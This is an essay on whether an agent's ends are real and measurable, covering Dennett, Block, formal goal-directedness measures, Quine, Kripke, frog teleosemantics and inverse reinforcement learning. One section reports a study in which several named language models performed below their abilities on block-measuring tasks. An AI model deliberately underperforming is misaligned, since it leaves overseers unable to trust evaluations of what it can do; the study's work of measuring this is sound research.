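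The Martians could presumably also calculate what the man at the pump would do if the handle broke, or if the house were empty. They would get every answer right without noticing what the answers have in common. Dennett claims that observers are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that its success is a matter of fact. This seems right about this case.

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gave a more exact test, by which a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". For example, one can always describe a picture made of 900 black and white dots by listing each dot. If the picture shows a row of black bars, one can instead describe the bars and list any stray dots as exceptions, which is shorter unless there are too many exceptions.

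His main example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that are each on or off. A single rule determines what each square does next from how many of its eight neighbours are on. In principle, one could build a chess-playing computer out of such squares, though it might need about ten trillion of them. One could predict its next move by applying the rule to every square through hundreds of thousands of steps, or one could work out the best move for White and expect the computer to make it. The second method is riskier, since the program may play badly, but it takes vastly less work.

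In this sense, ends can be objective without being states inside the agent. But an agent may still have more than one correct set of ends. Dennett describes two people who bet on the same series of data, one using a simple pattern with many exceptions and the other a complicated pattern with few. Both can get rich, and he sees no reason to call either wrong.

### Block's look-up machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block published an objection to behavioural accounts of intelligence that applies equally to ends. He imagined a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible typed conversation of up to, say, an hour. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It converses as well as a person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. Someone talking to it might predict its remarks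 very well by supposing that it wants to change the subject. Yet the machine only looks up entries in a list, and any aim behind its remarks belongs to the people who wrote those entries.

Dennett replies that a list of stored responses would need too many entries to be feasible. If the person typing had only ten sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, a conversation with a hundred such turns could go in 10^100 ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Dennett argues in *True Believers* that, because of this "combinatorial explosion", anything that behaves as flexibly as a person must have some compact and general way of representing the world. In practice, then, a mere list would never pass a test that looks only at behaviour.

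Block had anticipated this answer. His claim was about what intelligence is, so the machine only had to be possible in principle. He seems to me right about that, if one grants that the machine has no aims. If only a shortage of atoms stops a list from passing the test, then being predictable is very good evidence of having ends but is not the same as having them. That evidence may be enough for an observer of real people. But Dennett's reply is weaker for simple creatures in simple surroundings, because a mouse that only ever has to turn left or right needs a list with just two entries.

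### Agents and devices

An early attempt to make the intentional stance exact came from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. They suppose that any system is either a device, which responds to its inputs by a rule, or an agent, which does what best serves some goal apart from occasional mistakes. They give each hypothesis a probability of one half to begin with. They then calculate how probable the observed behaviour is under each, averaging over many possible rules and many possible goals. By Bayes' rule,

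P(agent) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the behaviour if the system is an agent, and D its probability if the system is a device.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, its next move could depend only on its last move and on what was in front of it. Under the agent hypothesis, its goal could be any one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles, it was more likely to be a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, because that balloon was hard to reach. When it moved randomly, the probability that it was a device was 92%, though neither hypothesis predicted its moves well.

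The answers depend on which rules and goals one considers. A triangle that followed the walls counted as a device, but "avoid walls" was not one of the four goals. Orseau and colleagues say that a simple rule for turning at walls removes the appearance of purpose. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple. They contrast it with the part of the Go program AlphaGo that chooses a move without searching ahead. Describing that part's rule would mean listing a vast set of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. By the same reasoning, Block's machine would count as an agent if a goal summarised its list well.

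### The maximum entropy measure

The next step was to replace the choice between agent and device with a score. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from a causal model that includes the agent's decisions and some of their results. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour, asks which goal fits best. MacDermott and colleagues ask how far the agent can be seen as pursuing a goal at all. The calculation goes as follows:

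1. Choose a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.
2. For each average level of utility that the agent could achieve, find the least committed policy that achieves it. This is the policy with the highest entropy, meaning that it is as random as it can be while still reaching that level.
3. See how well each of these policies predicts the agent's actual decisions.
4. Take the policy that predicts best, and measure how much better it does than giving every option the same probability.

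The second step covers every level of success so that clumsy agents can count as goal-directed too. Using the least committed policy ensures that the predictions rest on the goal and not on extra assumptions, such as a preference for turning left. In symbols, the score of an agent with policy π for a utility function U is

MEG(π, U) = max over p of E[ Σ ( log p(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here p ranges over the least committed policies for U, d is a decision, s is what the agent can observe when it makes the decision, and n is the number of options. The sum is over all decisions, and E is the average when the agent follows π.

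Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, equally often on the left and on the right. It can tell where the cheese is, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Let the utility be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not, so that the mouse averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Each least committed policy goes towards the cheese with some fixed probability q, whichever side the cheese is on. In natural logarithms, its score as a predictor is

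0.8 × log q + 0.2 × log(1 − q) − log(1/2)

The best choice is q = 0.8. The first two terms then come to −0.50, and since log(1/2) is −0.69, the mouse scores 0.19. Predicting that the mouse goes to the cheese more often, with q = 0.9, would give only 0.15. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so the first two terms come to 0 and the mouse scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

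The score measures how much evidence the behaviour provides that the mouse is pursuing the goal rather than moving at random. After 20 trials, the evidence would typically favour pursuit by about 47 to 1 for the 0.8 mouse and by about a million to 1 for the perfect mouse.

### Avoiders, side effects and means

A mouse that goes away from the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19. The least committed policies include those that do badly as well as those that do well, and q = 0.2 predicts this mouse exactly as well as q = 0.8 predicted the other. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that consistently missing the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than consistently getting it. They also suggest a simple fix: make the score negative if the agent does worse than it would by moving at random. With the original version, an observer has to check separately whether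 the mouse is seeking the cheese or avoiding it.

The choice of variables is a more serious difficulty. If the utility function can be about the agent's own actions, any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. Even the lectern would get a perfect score for staying where it is. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider only results, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. But the observer still has to decide which results to include, and a low score may mean only that the observer measured the wrong ones.

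The measure also cannot separate an intended effect from a side effect that always comes with it. If every stroke of the pump sends water to the house and makes a click, a utility function that rewards clicks predicts the man's pumping exactly as well as one that rewards water.

MacDermott and colleagues prove a related result about means and ends. Suppose that every path of influence connecting a decision to a later result T goes through a set of variables S. Then the agent's decision is at least as goal-directed towards S as towards T, provided that any utility function over each is allowed. They prove this by assigning each state of S the average utility of the results that follow from it. Every policy then has the same expected utility under the utility function over S as under the one over T, so any prediction made from T can also be made from S.

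For the man at the pump, let S be whether poisoned water reaches the house and T whether the chiefs die. If the chiefs are always at home and he pumps every morning, he scores 0.69 for both. Now suppose they are at home on half the mornings and he can see when they are. The theorem no longer applies to the water alone, because the chiefs' presence affects both his decision and whether anyone dies. If he pumps only when they are at home, he scores 0 for the water and 0.35 for the deaths. If he pumps every morning, he scores 0.69 for the water and 0.35 for the deaths. The observer can use prediction to tell means from ends here, but only because he has seen the man in situations where they require different actions.

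In one of MacDermott and colleagues' experiments, the goal that best predicted an agent's behaviour was the wrong one. They calculated the best policy for reaching any of four goal squares at the edge of a cliff. The reward behind this policy scored 18.9, but when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, the score was 35.4. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares made sharper predictions. If the agent had started elsewhere, it might have headed for the other squares, and the narrower attribution would have failed. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score covers only the situations an agent meets.

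### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard propose three cases in which, they argue, pursuing a goal becomes indistinguishable from behaving at random:

- A mouse wanders around a grid that contains no cheese. No route is any better than another for getting cheese.
- A stone takes the place of the mouse. It cannot move at all.
- A black hole takes the place of the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

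The measure already gives a sensible answer in the first two cases. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores zero for any utility function it cannot affect. All policies then do equally well, so the least committed one is random and predicts no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may resolve the case of the stone. They are less sure about the black hole, because the score depends on how one sets up the model. If the only outcome that matters is whether the mouse ends up in the hole, the score is zero for the same reason. If the model also includes the mouse's route, the mouse might score above zero for preferring one route, but that would not make it directed at the black hole.

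They also object that where there is no cheese, no behaviour can score above zero, so a score of zero does not show that the mouse is not after cheese. This seems to me the better objection. A mouse that searches every corner of the grid may well be looking for cheese, like Scheffler's cat at the empty hole, but it scores no more than one that wanders about. One could score the mouse over many grids, only some of which contain cheese, but the evidence would then come from what it does in other grids.

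Other agents make the calculation harder. If two mice compete for the same cheese and one walks away, it may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, the other mouse has to model a rival that is also modelling it, and Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation this requires grows exponentially.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property of a system, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. Dennett could accept the second point without the first. Once the variables are fixed, the 0.8 mouse scores 0.19 no matter who calculates it. But they are right that the calculation doesn't show which variables to use, which anyone trying to identify an unknown end needs to know first.

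### Ability, willingness and belief

A mouse might go to the cheese only 80% of the time because it has a poor sense of smell, or because it is not very hungry. It scores 0.19 in either case. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how much of its ability an agent uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

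The mouse would get the cheese half the time by moving at random, so its 80% success rate is 0.3 above chance. If its sense of smell is too weak for it to do better than 80%, its goal-directedness is 0.3 / 0.3 = 1. If it can smell the cheese perfectly, it could succeed every time, which is 0.5 above chance, so its goal-directedness is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

Everitt and colleagues applied this to eight language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025. In one task, a model was given three to five simulated blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement contained a random error. To find out how well a model could measure, they separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated the towers it would have built if its height estimates had errors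 of the same size. Other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.

Most of the models performed below their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but did not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, and the length of the text they had to process did not explain the shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

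These results are good evidence that a model can perform below its ability, but less clearly evidence that it is unwilling to do better. A model may be worse at measuring when it has other things to keep track of, although the models' logs nearly always contained a sensible plan. Everitt and colleagues also note that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early might then be pursuing another end, rather than this one half-heartedly. The method measures commitment to a goal that the experimenters have already specified, so it cannot identify any other ends the model has.

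An agent can also fail because it is mistaken about its situation. The man who pumps powdered chalk scores zero for the end of killing the chiefs if the model describes the water as it really is, since his pumping cannot affect whether they die. Dennett's version can easily attribute that end to him because it attributes beliefs along with wants. A formal measure can do the same only if its model describes the world as the agent believes it to be.

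Arghal and colleagues similarly judged a language model's moves against a map of the grid decoded from the model. They also counted a move as reasonable if it suited any of several likely positions of the model and the goal, and this standard accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. But allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to fit by chance.

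## Whether there is a fact about which end an agent has

In Dennett's view, neither of the two bettors who found different patterns in the same data need be wrong. If ends are patterns of this kind, two observers might attribute different ends to the man at the pump, predict everything he does equally well, and both be right. His end would then be semantically underdetermined. The general argument for this kind of underdetermination is short:

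1. Only facts of certain kinds can give an agent one end rather than another. They might be facts about its behaviour, its insides or its history.
2. All the facts of those kinds, taken together, fit several different ends equally well.
3. So nothing gives the agent any one of those ends rather than the others.

The two premises are hard to make plausible together. If only facts about behaviour count, it is fairly easy to show that they fit several ends, but harder to believe that nothing else matters. Counting every fact about the agent makes that second claim safe, but then someone has to show that all those facts together still fit several ends.

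The argument also requires the ends to be mutually exclusive. But the man may be pumping to fill the cistern as a means to killing the party chiefs, in which case the facts fit both ends because he has both.

### The rabbit

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine allowed very few kinds of fact to count. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains his argument about translation with his best-known example. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker of an unknown language says "Gavagai". A translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit", and checks by asking "Gavagai?" when other animals go by. The speaker says yes to another rabbit and no to an owl. A second translator who thinks it means "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part" would get the same answers, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one.

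The translator might point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the speaker says yes, "gavagai" would seem to mean the whole rabbit. But this assumes the translator has correctly identified the phrase for "is the same as". If the phrase instead means "is part of the same rabbit as", "gavagai" could just as well mean a rabbit part.

One can also describe a hunter's end in both ways, as catching a rabbit or as catching a collection of undetached rabbit-parts. He could not catch one without catching the other.

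Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence underdetermines every scientific theory, and nobody infers from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that translation has an additional problem, because the rival translations would all remain available even if we chose one complete theory of the physical world and so settled every physical fact. He thought that physical facts settle all the facts there are, so he concluded that no fact could make one of these translations right and the others wrong.

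This reply depends on more than physicalism. A brain and its history are physical too, but Quine held that only what speakers say, or would say, in observable circumstances is relevant to meaning. Someone who thinks a person's ends depend partly on which motive caused him to act has no reason to accept that restriction. Critics also object that, on Quine's view, speakers wouldn't know what they mean. His argument is therefore a serious problem mainly for those who think ends are nothing more than patterns in behaviour.

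### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) allows far more facts to count towards what someone means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out his example. A woman who has never dealt with numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57, and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus". The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are below 57, and otherwise it is 5. If she did mean quus, she should answer 5 to be consistent with her past use.

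Every sum she has ever done fits both suggestions. The sceptic asks which fact about her mind or behaviour makes it true that she meant plus. The sceptic also grants her a perfect memory and access to every such fact, so the challenge is not about how anyone could know what she meant.

In a passage reprinted in *Meaning and Rule-Following*, Kripke describes the ordinary belief that "my past intentions regarding addition determine a unique answer" in new cases. Intentions are like rules in that some future events accord with them and others don't. If someone intends to see a certain play on Wednesday, going to the theatre accords with the intention, but staying at home to mark exams does not.

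A quus-like end for the man at the pump would be to kill the party chiefs until the end of the month and protect them afterwards. Everything he has done so far fits this end as well as it fits the ordinary end of killing them.

The obvious reply is that he would not start protecting them next month. Kripke raised two problems for replies that appeal to what someone would do:

- Some numbers are so large that nobody could live long enough to add them. The woman has no disposition to give their sum, so her dispositions also fit a version of quus that differs from plus only for those numbers.
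- People are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If what she would say determines what she means, she has made no mistake and is correctly calculating some other function.

Simon Blackburn answered the first problem by comparing the woman's disposition to a glass's fragility. A fragile glass is disposed to break on a distant star, even though nobody could get it there intact, so perhaps her disposition extends to enormous numbers too. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could break there without being a different sort of object, whereas the woman would need a brain the size of the universe. We can learn little about her as she is from what she would do with such a brain.

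The problem of enormous numbers is less serious for most ends than for arithmetic, because the man at the pump can survive until next month, and what he would do then is a fact about him now. The problem is more serious for an end with no limits, such as never telling a lie. The problem of mistakes is as serious for ends as for arithmetic. A man who pumps powdered chalk does not do what would kill the chiefs, and calling this a mistake, rather than saying he is successfully pursuing something else, assumes what his end is.

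Kripke also considered the reply that plus is simpler than quus. He rejected it because he thought simplicity could help someone choose between hypotheses only if there was a fact for the hypotheses to be about. Appealing to an instruction in the woman's head doesn't help either, since the sceptic can reinterpret the instruction as easily as the word "plus".

Another response is that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic fact, which needs no explanation in terms of other kinds of fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this and the appeal to dispositions as the two most widely discussed direct answers. Applied to ends, this view allows the man to have a definite end even if his behaviour, brain and history do not determine one. But it does not explain how anything in him could be about killing the chiefs next month as well as this month.

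### A coin machine in Panama

Dennett's example is the "two-bitser", a device in an American soft-drink machine that accepts quarters. It also accepts certain worthless metal discs, and accepting them counts as a mistake only because the people who built and use the device wanted it to detect quarters.

Suppose someone ships the device to Panama. For some years American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and the device cannot tell the two coins apart. If a Panamanian drinks company chose it because it accepts quarter-balboas, accepting them is now correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake, though nothing inside the device has changed. If the device reached Panama by accident, Dennett thinks its first acceptance of a coin there means nothing until someone puts the device to use.

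Few people would object to this account of a coin machine, but Dennett controversially applies it to human beings as well. Natural selection shaped people without any specification of what their parts were for. He holds that when the facts support two interpretations of a person equally well, no deeper fact makes one of them correct.

Dennett imagines a tribe who use the word "glug" for an explosive gas in their marshes. The gas has always been methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, a different gas of the same general kind, and they call it glug. Dennett says that if nothing in their past use or present dispositions distinguishes methane from the wider kind, there is no answer to whether they are wrong. Teaching them chemistry would lead them to mean one or the other, but it would not reveal what they had meant before.

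The tribe is a better example of indefiniteness than the coin machine. When the drinks company chooses the machine for its work in Panama, the machine's purpose changes but is still definite. Its purpose is indefinite only in unusual circumstances, such as the accidental shipment. The tribe's case shows more generally that people may never have needed to draw a distinction, and that trying to find out which side of it they are on may put them there. The same may be true of the man at the pump, if he has never considered whether he wants the chiefs dead or merely out of power.

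Dennett lists Quine among his allies, but one can accept Dennett's claims about glug without accepting Quine's claims about rabbits. Jonathan Bennett complains in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that Quine's thesis has almost nothing to do with Dennett's serious interests, and that Dennett makes opponents unnecessarily by defending it.

### What the frog is snapping at

The leopard frog shoots out its tongue at any small, dark, moving thing. In a pond such things are often flies, but the frog will also swallow lead pellets tossed past it. Is the purpose of this behaviour to catch small, dark, moving things, to catch flies, or to get food?

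Most of the debate has been about the closely related question of what the signal in the frog's brain represents. This question belongs to a research programme called teleosemantics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, teleosemantic theories derive standards of truth and error from functions, usually the selected effects that explain why a trait exists. If the signal represents flies, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake, but if it represents small dark things, the frog is right.

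Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that natural selection cannot determine whether a frog's end is to catch flies or to catch small dark moving things. Where the two coincide, frogs that snapped at one also snapped at the other, so the same frogs survived under either description. He was adapting Kripke's argument that a finite history of behaviour fits many different rules.

Ruth Millikan replied that a rule must not only fit the past but also help to explain why earlier frogs did well. Swallowing pellets never helped a frog, so the snapping is not for catching pellets. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, finds this convincing, and it removes the strangest candidates. But the explanation of the frogs' success has three stages, and selection favoured the snapping for all of them. The frogs caught small dark moving things, by doing so they caught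 flies, and by catching flies they got food.

Millikan held that the signal represents food, because it exists to guide the tongue and snapping is worthwhile only if there is something to eat. But the fly also has to be free of poison, and it is unclear how many such conditions to include in what the signal represents. Karen Neander illustrated the problem with a male hoverfly that chases females. His ancestors passed on this behaviour only when they caught females who were fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs, so by Millikan's reasoning he seems to be mistaken whenever he chases a female that a bat is about to eat. Millikan later required that the animal be able to detect what it represents, but Manolo Martínez argued that even these very specific conditions would meet that requirement, in the relevant sense of "detect".

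Neander held that the frog's signal represents a small dark moving thing. A frog that snaps at a pellet is working as it should, so she found it strange to say that it has made an error. She thought people often make errors without malfunctioning because they make inferences, whereas the frog's response is hard-wired. The difficulty with her answer is that the signal depends even more directly on the pattern of light on the frog's retina, yet nobody thinks the frog is trying to catch a pattern of light.

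Many philosophers have looked for a better stopping point. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* cites more than a dozen who have tried to solve the problem. Frances Egan, commenting on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, says that no current naturalistic account picks out content as precise as people usually assume it is.

Bergman thinks the search for a single content is a mistake. Everyone in the debate agrees that small dark things trigger a frog's snapping and that food explains why frogs still snap at them. The two descriptions explain different things, and choosing one as "the" content of the signal explains nothing further. So he proposes that the signal has several contents at once. He also argues that if experts can't agree on what the right theory should say about frogs, the best explanation is that there is no single right answer. This argument is weaker, because many questions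 that experts disagreed about for a long time turned out to have answers.

The claim that several answers are right is easier to accept about ends than about what a signal represents. The frog catches a small dark thing in order to catch a fly, and catches a fly in order to eat, so these ends are compatible. When it swallows a pellet, it has succeeded in catching a small dark thing but failed to get food. One could also call the small dark thing a marker in Hill and colleagues' sense, a sign that prompts the behaviour but is not its goal. Neander might then be right about the signal while Millikan is right about what the snapping is for. This would still not settle whether the end is food in general or only safe food.

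Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, derive standards of success from how an organism maintains itself now, not from what selection favoured in the past. On their view, a heart is for pumping blood because the rest of the body depends on that pumping. The difference would matter for an animal whose surroundings had changed since it evolved. But it does not obviously settle which end a frog has, because catching small dark things, catching flies and getting food all help keep today's frog alive. Barandiaran and Rama themselves describe goals as nested in one another.

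A cleverer frog would narrow the answer. Bergman, developing an argument of Fred Dretske's, imagines one that learns to ignore small dark things when it has just heard the pop of an air gun. If its signal represented small dark things, the frog would now be failing to notice something it used to notice. It seems better to say that it was after flies, or something edible, all along and has become better at recognising them, though what the signal represents might instead have changed as the frog learned. Human beliefs and desires draw on far more kinds of evidence and guide far more kinds of action, so Bergman cautiously concludes that they can be definite even if the frog's signal is not. The frog's case is therefore little reason to doubt that the man at the pump has a definite end.

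### This cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger

Rajcic and Søgaard raise the same problem for formal measures of goal-directedness. Such a measure needs a goal to test, and they argue that there is no general way to decide how finely to specify it. A mouse walking towards some cheese might want that particular piece or any cheese at all. It might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later, or it might want only to stop being hungry. In general, a goal is a list of conditions, and one can always add another.

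An observer could answer many of their questions by experiment:

| Question about the mouse | A way to find out |
|---|---|
| Does it want this cheese or any cheese? | Swap the piece for another and see whether the mouse still goes to it. |
| Does it want to eat the cheese now? | Offer cheese in a box that will not open until later. |
| Does it want only one ingredient? | Separate the protein from the rest and offer both. |
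| Does it want to stop being hungry? | Feed it something else first. |
| Does it want to stop other mice from eating the cheese? | Take the other mice away. |

They also ask whether legal rights to the cheese would satisfy the mouse. A mouse granted those rights would keep walking, which is evidence that they would not satisfy it.

More generally, if a situation could meet the shorter list of conditions but not the longer one, an observer can create that situation and see what the mouse does. The experiment may be difficult or expensive, and its result may have several explanations, but this is epistemic underdetermination, which doesn't show that there is nothing to measure.

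Three sorts of question might remain after all the experiments:

- Some descriptions can never come apart. No experiment could give the mouse a whole cheese without giving it all the undetached parts of the cheese.
- The mouse may treat two things alike. If it runs to wax that smells of cheese, it may have mistaken the wax for cheese, or it may simply like things that smell that way. Whether it runs to the wax again after biting it is some evidence, but a mouse that never learned would leave us with the frog's problem.
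- The mouse may have no settled inclination. If it has never met buffalo cheese, whether it takes some may depend on which way it happens to be facing. Offering the cheese may also give it a taste for buffalo cheese that it did not have before, as chemistry lessons would change what the tribe means by "glug".

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, but only questions like these support that conclusion. They also argue that interpretations are equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context. But an interpretation that works in one context may fail in another. "It wants this piece of cheese" and "it wants any cheese" predict equally well until someone swaps the piece, and after that at most one still predicts well. Two attributions are equally correct in the sense that matters here only if they predict equally well in every context.

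### Interpretation, natural properties and vagueness

Davidson, Quine's former student, agreed with him that some indeterminacy survives all the evidence, but did not think this made meaning unreal. One can take "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, if one also takes "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is then true either way. Davidson compared this to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or centigrade, where having two scales does not make temperature unreal.

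The comparison with thermometers works well for Rome, and for rabbits and their undetached parts, because a simple rule converts one description into the other. It works less well when the interpretations differ over whether someone has made a mistake, since switching thermometers never makes that kind of difference. In another of Davidson's examples, someone calls emeralds "blue". An interpreter can say that by "blue" she means green and is right about emeralds, or that she means blue and is wrong about them. Davidson thought that nothing in the world decides between these interpretations. The case of the mouse and the wax is similar, since we can attribute to the mouse a desire for cheese and a false belief, or a desire for things that smell of cheese and a true belief.

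Davidson's main constraint on interpretation is the principle of charity, which requires the interpreter to make the speaker's behaviour as intelligible as possible. Without it, an interpreter could say that the man at the pump wants the chiefs to live long lives and believes that the poison is medicine. This would explain his pumping, but it would not fit what the poisoner has told him, or anything else he does on the assumption that poison kills, unless the interpreter attributed more and more strange beliefs to him. Charity therefore rules out many ends, though it may leave several that make equally good sense of his behaviour.

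David Lewis added a constraint that does not come from the interpreter. He held that some properties are more natural than others, in that they mark real similarities between things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* contrasts addition with quus, and being green with being "grue", which applies to green things observed before a certain time and to blue things not observed before it. Lewis introduced this distinction in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and listed the content of language and thought among its uses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*, he thought that people refer to certain properties rather than others that would fit equally well partly because the properties they refer to are objectively more eligible.

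This differs from saying that plus is the simpler hypothesis. On Lewis's view, as most readers understand it, naturalness helps to make it true that the woman meant plus, so it is one of the facts that Kripke's sceptic asked for. It would also count against the end of killing the chiefs this month and protecting them the next. (*The Role of Naturalness in Lewis’s Theory of Meaning* argues that the usual reading gets Lewis wrong.)

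One might still ask why real similarities in the world should help determine what somebody wants. People sometimes have very unnatural ends, such as owning every stamp that a certain country misprinted before 1900, so naturalness can at most be one consideration, weighed against how well an end fits the person. Naturalness is also of little use for identifying the frog's end, because neither food nor small dark moving things form an especially natural class. Similarly, nothing in physics suggests that a mouse should want cheese in general rather than this piece.

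In cases like these, it may be best to accept that ends can be vague. Baldness has borderline cases, but some men are certainly bald and others certainly are not. Bergman uses this to distinguish vagueness from the indeterminacy that Kripke's sceptic claims. If the sceptic is right, nothing constrains how a word applies to new cases, whereas vagueness leaves a limited range of answers, within which people can communicate perfectly well. The frog's signal is indeterminate only between things such as small dark objects, flies and food, and it certainly does not represent helicopters.

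Nobody can say exactly where a mountain stops, but Everest is still objectively bigger than a molehill. An end can be vague in the same way without being unreal. It may be indefinite whether the mouse wants cheese or anything that smells like it, but definite that it does not want chalk. A measure can allow for this by reporting how well each candidate goal fits the behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that existing measures may be useful tools so long as people state the assumptions behind them. This is more reasonable than their claim that no objective measurement is possible.

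### Whether the argument would undermine all meaning

Kripke's argument, if it is sound, applies to anything that has content, not just to ends, because, as Boghossian observed, it relies only on features of content. If no fact makes it true that the man intends to kill the chiefs, then by the same reasoning no fact makes it true that "snow is white" is about snow, or that the sceptic's own premises mean what they seem to mean. Kripke himself called this conclusion "insane and intolerable".

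He tried to keep talk of meaning while giving up the facts that the sceptic had asked for. The two most obvious ways of doing this both have problems. The first is to say that all statements about meaning are false but worth making because they help people deal with each other. For example, a shopper who wants five apples is better off with a grocer who "means plus". But a useful practice needs standards that people can follow or break, and there are no such standards if no one ever follows a rule. The second is to say that statements about meaning serve some purpose other than stating facts. But they would still have correct and incorrect uses, and something must determine which are which.

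George Wilson drew the milder conclusion that the sceptic has refuted only one account of what facts about meaning would have to be like. Critics reply that his own account is open to the same challenge.

This gives anyone who believes that words have meanings a good reason to think that Kripke's argument has a false premise, though it doesn't identify which one. It also means that no one can use the argument to show that ends in particular are unreal while still treating beliefs, measurements and the argument itself as meaningful.

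The arguments about the frog, the tribe and the mouse do not have this consequence, because each concerns one particular case and leaves only a limited range of answers open there. They give no reason to doubt that the man who has agreed to the poisoning is pumping to get poison into the house, not to move his shadow across the rockery.

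## Whether behaviour can single out one end

Even if the man at the pump has a definite end, watching him may not reveal it. An observer has to work out from his actions what he wants, what he believes and how sensibly he acts on those wants and beliefs. A mistake about one can offset a mistake about another, so a wrong account can still predict everything he does.

### Beliefs and desires

In the 1950s the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach raised a problem for behaviourists, who hoped to explain what mental states are in terms of the behaviour they lead to. A desire leads to particular behaviour only in someone with suitable beliefs, and a belief only in someone with suitable desires, so no behaviour results from a desire alone or a belief alone. Place (1999) discusses Geach among the critics of the behaviourist Gilbert Ryle.

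The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives an example of how people use beliefs and desires together to predict behaviour. If Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party this evening, one can predict that he will act accordingly, presumably by staying away. But an observer who knows only that Jay stayed at home cannot tell which of two opposite desires he had. He may have wanted to avoid Sally and believed that she would be there, or he may have wanted to see her and believed that she would not.

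The observer could try to find out what Jay believed. If a friend told Jay that Sally was coming and Jay nodded, he probably believed it, and so he was probably avoiding her. But the nod is evidence of his belief only if he wanted to be honest with his friend, so the observer would have to assume that Jay had this other desire.

This circle was a serious problem for the behaviourists, because a circular definition explains nothing. It is less serious for an observer, who can try to work out an agent's beliefs and wants together. If Jay also misses a lunch, a concert and a wedding that Sally attends, and goes to everything else, he is probably avoiding her, since otherwise he must have been wrong about her plans every time. The observer has to assume, though, that Jay's wants stay the same and that he acts sensibly on them.

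### Inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists study a mathematical version of this problem called inverse reinforcement learning, in which they try to infer the reward function behind a given policy. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, where they start with a reward function and look for a policy that earns as much reward as possible.

The agent's environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Researchers usually assume that the agent knows how its environment works and that its policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy would earn more reward on average. The first assumption avoids the difficulty about Jay by giving the agent true beliefs, which the observer shares.

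Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. In the form that Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give to the result, a reward function R fits a policy π exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward for each state, I is the identity matrix, and P_π and P_a list the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the agent's expected total discounted reward from each state under its policy. The condition means that the agent would never gain by taking another action once and then going back to its policy.

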